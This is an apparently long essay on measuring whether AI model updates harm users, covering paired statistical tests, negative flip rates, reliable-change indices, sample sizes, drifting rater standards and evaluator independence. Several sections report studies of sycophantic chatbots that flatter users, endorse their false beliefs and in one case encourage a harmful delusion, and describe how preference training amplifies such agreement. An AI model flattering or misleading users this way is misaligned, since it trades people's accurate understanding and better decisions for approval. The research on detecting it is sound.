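Medical researchers have the same problem when one person answers many questions. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compares patients' answers with those their relatives gave for them, and each pair of people answered several questions. The researchers used an adjusted test by Durkalski and colleagues. For AI, the evaluator would take the number of tasks on which only the old version succeeded for each user, subtract the number on which only the new one did, and divide by that user's total number of tasks. If d is the result for one user, then

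adjusted statistic = (sum of all d)² / (sum of all d²)

If every task came from a different user, this would give the same 13.1 as before. With ten novelists, the result depends on how they share the net loss of 24 tasks. If each has a net loss of 2 or 3, the statistic is 9.6 and the evidence is still strong. But if one novelist has a net loss of 12 and the others have 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, it drops to 3.3, with p at about 0.07. The success rates are the same in both cases, but in the second there isn't enough evidence that the update hurts novelists in general. (With only ten people, these p-values are rough.)

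Recruiting more users is usually better than asking the same users for more tasks. Three tasks each from 400 people would take about as much judging as 60 tasks each from 20, but evaluators would learn much more about users in general from the larger group.

### Negative flips in real updates

A negative flip is a task that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) divides the number of negative flips by the total number of tasks, which gives 6 per cent in the worked example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of tasks the old version got right, which gives 7.5 per cent. The second rate is closer to what users want to know, which is how much of what used to work has stopped working.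 Either rate is fine as long as the evaluator says which one they used.

Early work mostly tried to prevent negative flips. Echterhoff and colleagues trained a small add-on that kept the new model's behaviour closer to the old one's, and reduced the rate of negative flips by up to 40 per cent in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. They also argued that users may mind when one wrong answer replaces another, because people learn to work around a model's mistakes. The four counts in the worked example don't include such changes.

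Zhu, Liu and colleagues showed in *FlipGuard* (2024) that post-training itself causes flips. They compared a model before and after training on people's preferences, and counted a flip whenever a judge rated the later answer worse. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, direct preference optimisation on one general set of preferences produced flips on 39.9 per cent of prompts. This fell to 31.9 per cent when they adjusted the training to limit changes to the model wherever it seemed to be getting worse. However, two other automated judges gave original rates of 24.1 and 55.9 per cent, so the figure depended heavily on the judge.

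Sheng and Lu studied six updates on six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Their main analysis leaves out the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 because the new model was so much stronger. In the other five, the new version failed between 2.6 and 55.2 per cent of the problems the old version had solved. The lowest share was for Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 on school mathematics. The highest was for an update to Mistral on harder mathematics, where the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems the old one had solved, even though overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

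Some of those lost successes were probably lucky guesses. On GPQA, where each question has four options, the models scored close to the 25 per cent they would get by guessing. The new versions lost 29 to 47 per cent of the old successes, but a model that had guessed right once would often guess wrong the next time even without an update.

Sheng and Lu mainly aimed to predict which answers would flip. They tried signals such as how confident the new model was and how far its word probabilities had moved from the old model's. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and was usually enough for easier mathematics, while comparing the models' probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and code. They also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of tasks back to the old model, but only one of three cases showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems.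 An outside evaluator therefore can't yet predict an update's losses from such signals, and most commercial developers don't publish the necessary data anyway, so the evaluator has to test the tasks directly.

Sheng and Lu used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading assistants. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, found similar losses in more recent commercial models. They asked successive versions of Gemini, GPT and other models to judge how relevant passages were to search queries. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human judges more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7 per cent of the passages that 3.1 had graded correctly.

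### Flips that happen by chance

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so some results would flip even without an update. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same command, 1.3 per cent of its results flipped. They had set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero, so the differences came from rounding errors in the calculations. On one benchmark, raising the temperature to 0.3 made about 20 per cent of results flip on each run. Chishti and colleagues also saw answers to identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. For example, a function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change by the provider, but ordinary randomness could also have caused the difference.

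The remedy is to run the old version twice on a random share of the tasks and have users judge both answers without knowing that they come from the same version. Suppose that, scaled up to 1,000 tasks, only the first answer succeeds on 35 and only the second on another 35. Then about 35 of the old version's 800 successes, or 4.4 per cent, would have disappeared even without the update, so only about 3 points of the 7.5 per cent loss are due to it. The overall gain is still 3 points, because chance gains and losses cancel out.

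A high flip rate doesn't prove that a model has got worse. Kübler and colleagues tested two compressed versions of the same model, which flipped 8.7 and 9.0 per cent of results. The first showed no loss of accuracy, while the second scored 0.79 points lower. The evaluator needs to know how many flips are gains and how many are losses.

Judges vary too, and their errors don't always cancel. In *Agaram 2.5B*, an automated grader marked 57 of 100 replies as usable, then graded the same replies again and marked only 46. It changed 13 verdicts, all on borderline answers, so 12 must have gone from usable to unusable and one the other way. McNemar's statistic for that split is 9.3 (p of about 0.002), which looks like clear evidence of a decline even though the replies were identical and only the grader's strictness had changed. The developers responded by averaging several passes and comparing versions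 only when the grader had marked them together.

Human judges are also stricter on some days than others. If users judged the old version in May and the new one in June, a change in their mood or standards could produce the same kind of false loss. Judging both answers in one sitting largely prevents this, but tracking how the judges change over many updates requires a frozen reference model, an unchanging version that users judge repeatedly.

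### Telling a real change from an unreliable score

Clinical psychologists face a similar question about individual patients. If someone's depression score drops by 8 points during therapy, has the person improved, or would the score have moved that much anyway? In 1991 Jacobson and Truax proposed the Reliable Change Index, which *The Duration-Adjusted Reliable Change Index* explains as a way to find changes too large to put down to measurement error. The formula is

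index = change in score / (SD × √(2(1 − r)))

SD is the standard deviation of people's scores, and r is the reliability of the questionnaire, from 0 to 1. The 2 accounts for error in both the first and second scores. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen about 5 per cent of the time if nothing had changed.

With an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.84, the bottom of the fraction is 10 × √0.32, or about 5.7, so a change must exceed 1.96 × 5.7, or about 11 points. If a user's score for an assistant fell from 70 to 62 after an update, the evaluator couldn't tell whether that user had lost anything, but a fall to 55 would be convincing evidence of a loss. With the reliability of 0.63 that Kawaguchi and colleagues found for their cancer questionnaire, the threshold would be about 17 points.

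A change can be reliable without being large enough to matter, or the reverse. *Developing an Emotion- and Memory-Processing Group Intervention for PTSD with complex features*, a small study of group therapy, applied both standards. On one scale of trauma symptoms, six participants' scores changed enough to count as clinically significant, but only four changed reliably. So at least two people had a change that would matter if it was real but could have been measurement error.

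*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the index to language models by treating each test question as a patient and a model update as the therapy. It compared two pairs of small open models, Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. The test had 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times, and its score on a question was the share of those answers that were right.

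Qwen's accuracy rose by 2.8 points. It did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, with no reliable change on the other 72 per cent. Among the questions that changed, the median shift was 9 answers out of 10, so a typical one went from nearly always wrong to nearly always right, or the reverse. Economics, physics and psychology all improved, but more law questions got worse than better, so anyone who chose the newer Qwen for legal work because of its higher average would have chosen the worse model. For Llama, physics was the subject that got worse.

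Cacioli also used the two Llama models to compare the index with the usual practice of running each question once. Single runs missed 42 per cent of the changes that the index counted as reliable, and 25 per cent of the changes that single runs flagged were not reliable.

These figures need caution. The paper gives two different shares of changed questions for Llama, 45 and 62 per cent of those it could analyse, so the Qwen results are safer to quote. Cacioli also used one error estimate for all questions, although a model's answers vary much more on some than on others. For Qwen, a difference of two right answers out of ten was enough to count as reliable, but if a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least that much about half the time by luck alone. Cacioli reports that estimating the error separately by difficulty found even more reliable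 changes. The best reason to believe the Qwen result, though, is the size of the shifts, because luck would hardly ever take a model from one right answer in ten to ten in ten.

Users won't judge ten answers to the same request, so an evaluator could use this method only for tasks that a program can check. For other tasks, the evaluator can calculate the index for each user from that user's questionnaire scores.

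### How many tasks are enough?

A comparison with too few tasks can miss a serious loss, and a developer could then report that it found none. The number an evaluator needs depends on the size of the change and on how often the versions disagree. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change (a power of 80 per cent) at the usual cutoff of 0.05, the approximate number is

tasks = 7.85 × share of disagreements / (change in success rate)²

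In the worked example, the two versions disagreed on 15 per cent of tasks, and the success rate changed by 3 percentage points. Detecting a change of that size with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level takes 7.85 × 0.15/0.03², or about 1,300 tasks. The study had only 1,000, so its power was about 69 per cent, and it would have missed a real change of this size about three times in ten.

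| Change in success rate | Tasks needed if versions disagree on 15% | Tasks needed if versions disagree on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11,800 | 23,500 |
| 3 points | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 5 points | 470 | 940 |
| 10 points | 120 | 230 |

These numbers apply to each group of tasks separately. The 200 creative tasks were enough to detect a 12-point fall, but detecting a 3-point fall would have taken about 1,900. An evaluator with a limited budget is therefore better off choosing five groups than fifty. The formula assumes that each task comes from a different user, so more tasks are needed if some users contribute several.

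An A/B test needs more judgements than the paired comparison. Detecting a rise from 80 to 83 per cent with an A/B test would take about 2,600 tasks in each group, or 5,200 judgements. The paired comparison takes 2,600 judgements, two for each of 1,300 tasks.

Averaging several answers to each question can further reduce the number of questions needed. Wang calculates that on a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference between two models that researchers could detect the ordinary way was about 11 points. Pairing the results lowered this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowered it to between 2 and 4. Marking the extra answers takes little effort when a program does it but much more when people do, and a user who has to judge the same email eight times will probably stop reading carefully.

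Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out tasks whose results are unlikely to change. In ten runs of one model, the results of 5,604 of 12,032 questions never changed, so testers could drop nearly half the set and still keep most of the informative questions. This works for automated checks, but it would distort a sample of users' own tasks, so the evaluator could no longer tell how often the assistant succeeds in ordinary use.

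### Turning complaints into tests

A blind comparison finds losses among the tasks that users happen to bring. Once users have reported a particular failure, testing for it directly on every new version takes less work. *GRAFITE* (Lee, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from IBM that does this. When a user gives an answer a thumbs-down, an expert decides whether the answer reveals a real fault. If it does, the expert records the fault as an "issue" and writes several tests for it. A panel of language models then grades each new version on all the tests, and a person can overrule the panel.

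Lee and colleagues demonstrated the tool with 20 issues and 110 tests on four Llama models. From Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick, the overall score rose from 57.9 to 63.2 per cent, but the general reasoning score fell from 83.3 to 33.3 per cent. There were only six reasoning tests, so the drop is only a reason to look further. One of the three judges was also one of the models under test, which the researchers acknowledge is a known source of bias. Eight people who had used the tool rated it 3.88 out of 5 overall.

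The judges and the model that sorts users' comments should stay the same from one version of the assistant to the next. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini as a judge, exact agreement with human grades on one set of passages fell from 55.8 to 35.6 per cent, though it rose with a different set of instructions. An upgrade to the judge could therefore look like a change in the assistant. Tests written from past complaints can't reveal a loss that nobody has complained about yet, so they work best when run between blind comparisons, not in place of them.

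### What users can recognise, and what one task can't show

Even with the names hidden, regular users may recognise a version by its style, such as its use of bullet points. The evaluator could reformat both answers, but that might remove what users miss. It is better to ask users, after they have judged both answers, to guess which came from the new version. If they guess right much more than half the time, the comparison wasn't blind. The evaluator can then report results separately for users who said they couldn't tell, although these users may care less about style.

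Seeing two answers together also makes their differences more noticeable than they would be in everyday use. A user may call a plain answer a failure because a livelier one is beside it, even if they would have been content with the plain answer alone. To measure this effect, the evaluator could show some users only one answer, chosen at random, and compare their success rates with those from the paired comparison.

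Long conversations are hard to pair because each user message after the first depends on what the assistant wrote before it. "Make the second paragraph warmer" may suit one version's reply and make no sense for the other's. The evaluator can let users continue each conversation separately, but then the two versions are no longer doing quite the same task.

Some effects take weeks to appear. Someone who has used the old version for a year knows how to phrase requests for it, so the new one may do badly at first and improve as the user learns. Users may also enjoy a flattering assistant on each task but make worse decisions after a month with it. To look for such effects, the evaluator could give each user both versions, unnamed and in random order, for a few weeks each, and ask the same questions at the end of each period. This takes much longer than a paired comparison and requires the developer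 to keep the old version running. Users may also carry habits from the first period into the second.

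## When users' reports mislead, and how to correct for it

Honest, careful users can report a loss that didn't happen or miss one that did. Their standards may rise, a flattering answer may win them over, or they may misjudge how much time the assistant saves them. People with the strongest feelings are the most likely to give feedback. A blind paired comparison prevents some of these errors, but an evaluator who follows an assistant through several updates has to check for the others.

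### Rising standards

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used these votes to test whether people judge the same model more harshly over time. They analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. They could rely on this because each model was either a dated version that its developer had frozen or an open model with a single published set of parameters.

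For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose between those periods in all fourteen, and from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. But rankings held steady, and the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend during 2024, when visitors cast 92 per cent of the votes. It stayed at about two-thirds throughout the year.

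Both results make sense if visitors compare each answer with a minimum standard. Suppose someone would rate two answers 60 and 50 out of 100 and accepts anything above 55. They vote for the first answer. A year later they expect at least 65, so they vote "both are bad", even though they still think the first answer is better.

The same voters became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who votes, such as enthusiasts arriving first and sceptics later, probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher on their first vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. Harder questions probably don't fully explain it either, because the rise was still 1.57 points a month after Chen and colleagues allowed for the prompt's language, length, subject and difficulty, and 1.30 points on easy English prompts alone. However, they couldn't read the prompts, and they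 identified voters by network address, which several people may share. They also couldn't tell from the votes whether people demanded more or got better at spotting flaws.

The study's title claims more than its evidence supports. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out models that might have changed, so their results can't show that complaints about updated products are mistaken. Anthropic's users, for example, were right about the bugs in Claude. The votes also end in August 2024, and nobody knows whether standards have kept rising at the same pace.

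Health researchers call this problem response shift: people's reports change because their standards have changed, not because the thing they are reporting on has. In medicine it often hides a decline. Someone who can no longer climb stairs may get used to it and keep rating their health as good. On Chatbot Arena, it instead made unchanged models look worse. One medical remedy is to ask patients after treatment to rate again how they were before it, so that both ratings use the same standard, but this relies on memory. AI evaluators can avoid that weakness by keeping an old model and showing people its answers again.

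### Correcting with a frozen reference model

Suppose complaints about an assistant rise from 18 to 24 per cent of answers after an update. Over the same months, complaints about a frozen reference model, which the evaluator has mixed unlabelled into the same study, rise from 17 to 22 per cent. The reference model is the same as before, so the evaluator can attribute its 5-point rise to changes in the judges and their tasks, and subtract it:

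loss due to the update = (24 − 18) − (22 − 17) = 1 point

Without the reference model, the evaluator would have reported a loss six times as large.

Chen and colleagues tested this kind of correction on 18 unchanged models with many votes. Before the correction, 17 appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average rise in "both are bad" votes was 1.40 points a month. The researchers then estimated the drift for each model from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that estimate, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Three models still seemed to be getting significantly worse and one significantly better, so the correction works well on average but can be wrong about a particular model.

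The 1 point left over in the example therefore proves little. If the two surveys were five months apart, a leftover drift of 0.19 points a month would account for nearly all of it. The margin of sampling error is larger still, about 3.5 points either way with 2,000 independent ratings behind each of the four percentages. The evaluator should report that the study found no clear loss but could have missed a small one.

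The correction also assumes that standards rise equally for both models. On Chatbot Arena, the rise was about the same for weak and strong pairs, but it was 2.12 points a month for pairs of open models and 1.41 for pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions. Using several reference models, including some that resemble the product, is safer. Chen and colleagues also suggest showing people the same saved answers to the same prompts, which rules out changes in the tasks and avoids the need to keep an old model running.

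Evaluators should keep the uncorrected figure too. If people now use an assistant for harder work, it meets less of their need even if it hasn't changed. The 24 per cent describes how satisfied users are today, while the 1 point is the best estimate of the update's effect on them.

A paired comparison done in one sitting hardly needs this correction, but comparing the results of two updates months apart does.

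### Flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it for eight rounds with one of two chatbots based on GPT-4o. According to the instructions in Cheng and colleagues' preprint (2025), one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as the opposite.

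People who talked to the approving chatbot were about 1 point more convinced, on a 7-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers about 9 per cent higher for quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Two further experiments with imagined conflicts had similar results. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after reading a disapproving answer, compared with 50 per cent after an approving one.

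This experiment had no neutral chatbot, a serious gap that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. People may have been marking down the chatbot that criticised them rather than rewarding the one that flattered them. The researchers also measured what people intended to do about their real conflicts, not whether they did it.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Participants rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support, for recognising their strengths and for giving them certainty, but no higher for practical advice or new perspectives. In another, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging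 chatbots, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

These results suggest asking separately whether an answer was useful and whether it was pleasant, because a single satisfaction score mixes the two. But separate questions won't remove the problem. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people found conversations with the sycophantic chatbot both more helpful and more understanding.

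In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared approval with accuracy for four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts. They tested how often each version gave the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly pushed for a wrong one. They then had 200 people discuss topics such as the four-day week with one of the versions and rate it out of 5.

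| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction (3.76 for satisfaction) |
| Ordinary, with no added instructions | 59.6% | Highest for satisfaction (4.41) |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |

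Adding flattery to the ordinary version didn't make people like it more, perhaps because it was already quite agreeable. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The most accurate version lost approval, but the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or the way it was done. They also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly chose a wrong answer over a right one.

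### How a slight bias grows in training

Ratings that favour flattery do more damage when developers train on them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model initially agrees with it 30 per cent of the time and corrects it 70 per cent of the time. Raters slightly prefer agreement, choosing it in 55 of 100 comparisons. The usual way of turning comparisons into rewards gives agreement an advantage equal to the logarithm of those odds:

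reward gap = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20

Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(β × 0.20), where β is again the strength of training. With β at 10, the odds rise about 7.4-fold, and the model agrees with the false belief 76 per cent of the time. If raters had preferred correction by the same margin, the same training would have reduced agreement to about 5 per cent. Whether training on preferences increases or reduces sycophancy therefore depends on what raters reward.

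Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When they selected the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others, as their theory predicts.

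They also propose that developers subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the raters' bias and keep agreement at 30 per cent. Developers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief or the model endorses it only by omission.

The researchers conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. The study did not test this, but an evaluator who asks users about their own tasks is collecting that kind of rating.

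### Detecting flattery in the results

The clearest sign of flattery is that approval rises while accuracy or later usefulness falls, especially on tasks where users reveal what they hope to hear. An evaluator can test for it by running the same task with and without the user's opinion. Naveed and Fain did this with poems, arguments and mathematical work. Adding a remark that the user really liked the work made feedback from the ordinary version of the assistant more positive in 94.7 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the remark had no effect. An update that raises this percentage has probably made the assistant more sycophantic, even if users like it.

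The evaluator can also ask independent people to judge a random sample of the chatbot's answers without knowing which view the user held. The evaluator can ask users directly about flattery, too. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than the others. But users may not notice flattery without being asked about it. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair. A direct question belongs at the end of the questionnaire, where it can't influence users' other answers.

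### Misjudged benefit

People can also be wrong about facts, such as how long their work took. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

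That slowdown had probably become a speedup by early 2026, according to METR (2026), which began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI for ten programmers from the original trial and 4 per cent less for 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. The true gain may be much larger, because between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment was missing many of the tasks where AI helps most.

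People's errors in estimating how much AI speeds them up are still a reason for caution, though the slowdown no longer is. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" the more robust lesson of the first trial. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers the following spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when respondents were asked in various ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times. Both answers could be right, because a researcher who uses AI to build an elaborate chart in an hour saves days on a task that may not have been worth doing. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value, which could mean that they had learned to be realistic or had become too sceptical.

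These studies compared working with AI to working without it, so they don't show how badly people misjudge the difference between two versions of an AI. Some errors would cancel out when an evaluator compares versions. If users always underestimate the time they spend fixing a text by a quarter, an increase from 12 to 16 minutes is reported as an increase from 9 to 12, and the evaluator still finds that the time has risen by a third. But the comparison can mislead if an update changes the size of the error. Suppose fixing a text takes 12 minutes with both versions, but the new one is so pleasant to work with that users report 6 minutes instead of 9. The evaluator would then conclude that the time had fallen by a third, although it hadn't changed.

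The evaluator can check users' reports by timing a random sample of tasks for each version, with users' permission, and comparing the records with what those users report. If the gap between the two differs from one version to another, a comparison based on the reports may be wrong. Time records can also mislead, as when METR's programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, so the evaluator should also ask what the user produced and whether it was worth producing.

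### Attachment and self-selection

The people who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o chose to speak, so an evaluator can't work out from such protests how many users an update has hurt. Suppose a loss affects 5,000 of an assistant's 100,000 users, and one in five of those affected complains online. The evaluator sees 1,000 complaints, the same number as if the loss had affected only 1,000 users and all of them had complained.

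Self-selection can also hide enthusiasm. In METR's second experiment, some of the keenest users of AI refused to take part. A low response rate is a warning sign that results may be skewed towards either complaints or enthusiasm. A large difference between the complaints people volunteer and the answers of a random sample is another warning sign, and only the random sample can show how common a loss is.

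Attachment is harder to correct for, because it may be part of what the user has lost. It can also develop quickly. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though it kept no memory between conversations. Averaged over the trial, they felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives.

An evaluator can invite people who miss an old version to compare it blind with the new one. If they still prefer the old version's answers, they have probably lost something in the answers. If they prefer it only when they know its name, the loss may lie in the familiar relationship or in having had no say in the change. Such a loss is still real. Someone who talked to the old assistant every evening has lost a source of comfort, even if the assistant had been encouraging a harmful delusion. The evaluator should record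 the distress and the harm separately. OpenAI could reduce the distress with longer notice or help in moving to a new model, without bringing back the harmful behaviour.

### Whose judgement should prevail?

Sometimes a user accurately reports what they want, but the developer or an outside expert believes it would be bad for them. For example, the user may want a warmer, more agreeable assistant.

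One argument for following users' preferences is that only users know what they want from a conversation. Many want comfort and know that they are getting it from a machine. In the choice experiment, a majority picked the sycophantic chatbot after trying the alternatives. Researchers have also measured only modest harm in ordinary users. After three weeks, people in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, and they spent no less time with others. A company allowed to override its users for their own good can also justify almost any unpopular change that way, including one that mainly saves it money.

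A developer that overrides users' choices for their own good can be accused of paternalism, and the accusation is serious when the developer also profits from the result. For example, a developer that shortens answers to cut costs could say it is protecting users from depending too much on the assistant, and users would have no way to prove otherwise.

Those who put longer-term interests first reply that a rating given straight after a conversation isn't an informed choice, because someone who mistakes flattery for objective advice hasn't agreed to be flattered. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people mentioned most often when asked what they expect of AI. A developer that puts accuracy above approval may therefore be following its users' considered wishes rather than overruling them. One user's preference for flattery can also affect people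 who had no say in it, such as the friend who never gets an apology, or other users whose assistant changes because a developer trained it on that user's ratings. Cheng and colleagues argue on such grounds that developers should aim for long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction, and that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before release.

An evaluator can narrow the dispute by testing whether users keep their preference once they are better informed. Users could choose between two answers, then learn that one contains an error or leaves out the other person's side of the story, and choose again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, but they didn't test this. Asking again after a month would also help, although someone who has grown attached to an assistant may defend it for that reason.

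The paternalism objection is strongest when an adult understands what an agreeable assistant does and wants it anyway, and this harms no one else. In that case, the user's informed preference should normally decide, unless there is much stronger evidence of harm than a difference of a fifth of a point on a 7-point scale. The objection is weak when users don't know that an answer is false, or when the mistake harms somebody else. The experiments so far give evaluators enough reason not to treat approval as proof of benefit, but they don't show that everyone who misses a warmer assistant is better off without it.

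### When users, experts and objective results disagree

Each kind of evidence deserves the most weight on the questions it directly addresses. Objective results can settle whether a program runs or how long a task took. Users know whether an answer served their purpose, and experts may recognise consequences that users haven't yet experienced. The table applies this principle to an update, assuming the experts judged the answers blind.

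| Users report | Experts find | Objective results | Likely explanations | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | No change | No change | Rising standards, self-selection, or a loss that nobody else measured | Check the frozen reference model and a random sample. If the loss remains in a blind comparison, report it |
| Worse | Better | Better | The new version corrects users more, or has lost warmth | Compare tasks where users were mistaken with the rest. Report the gain and the loss separately |
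| Worse | Worse | No change | The tests miss something | Report a loss and write a test for it |
| Better | Worse | Worse | Flattery, or a failure that users can't see | Do not count the approval as a gain. Remove users' opinions from the prompts and test again |
| Better | No change | Slower | Misjudged benefit | Use the recorded times for speed, and ask users what else they valued |
| No change | Worse | Worse | A hidden loss, such as a missing source | Report a loss, and ask users again after they have used the answer |
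| Better | Worse | None available | A dispute about values, or harm that takes time to appear | Give users the experts' reasons and ask again. Follow them for several weeks and publish both views |

The results from Naveed and Fain show why a single row won't always be enough. If a developer replaced their ordinary chatbot with the accurate version, users would report a loss of respect and satisfaction, the accuracy test would show a large gain, and the emails would be no better or worse. An evaluator would have to report all three results, then find out whether a more tactful version could keep the accuracy without losing users' approval.

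The evaluator should publish this table before the results arrive, along with the list of losses and the minimal important differences.

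## Who should run the measure, and what access they need

A measure's independence depends on the terms the evaluator works under as well as on who the evaluator is. Even if the evaluator publishes every rule in advance, the developer can prevent it from reporting results by withdrawing the old version or vetoing publication.

### Five separate questions about independence

We can learn more about an evaluation's independence by asking who chose the outcomes, who paid, who holds the data, who may publish, and who can stop a release than by asking only whether an outsider ran it, as people often do. An evaluation can be independent in some of these respects and not in others. A university team may write its own questions with public money but depend on the developer for every conversation it studies. A contractor may hold all the data but need the developer's approval to publish.

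Each kind of dependence distorts the results differently. A developer that chooses which outcomes to measure can leave out warmth, and nobody will find out if it fell. A developer that pays the evaluator gives it a reason to please the developer, and one that holds the data can decide which conversations the evaluator sees.

A developer that controls publication can mislead readers even if every report is accurate. Suppose an evaluator tests ten updates and finds serious losses in five. If the developer blocks four of those five reports, the public sees six reports, one of which describes serious losses. Readers would conclude that about 17 per cent of the updates caused serious losses, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

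### What outsiders can and can't find out

In some areas, outsiders already report in much more detail than developers do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. It covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the work of labelling data and moderating content. Reporting on each subject was scored for detail from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the result and its context). Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

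The gap exaggerates the difference in effort. The researchers found the third-party sources by searching for evaluations of these subjects, so a paper on bias had plenty to report about it, whereas a developer's release report has to cover a whole model. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not whether the evaluation was sound. Some members of the research coalition disclose that they had worked on models or evaluations in the study.

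Outsiders did well on subjects they could investigate by testing the model, such as bias, but they could assess very little of what happens inside the company. Only 8 per cent of developers' release reports covered data labelling and moderation work, and third parties could add almost nothing, because only the developer knows how many people did which tasks and in which countries. Environmental impact is difficult to assess for a similar reason. One interviewee complained that some computing providers won't even give the zip code of their data centre.

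For a model update, the equivalent facts are what the developer changed, when, and for which users, and a panel of users cannot supply any of them.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work for companies and non-profit developers. One, from a company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies don't report environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Developers' reporting on these costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, so lack of know-how can't be the whole explanation. The interviewees' complaints about a shortage of staff and sound methods are more convincing for privacy and labour.

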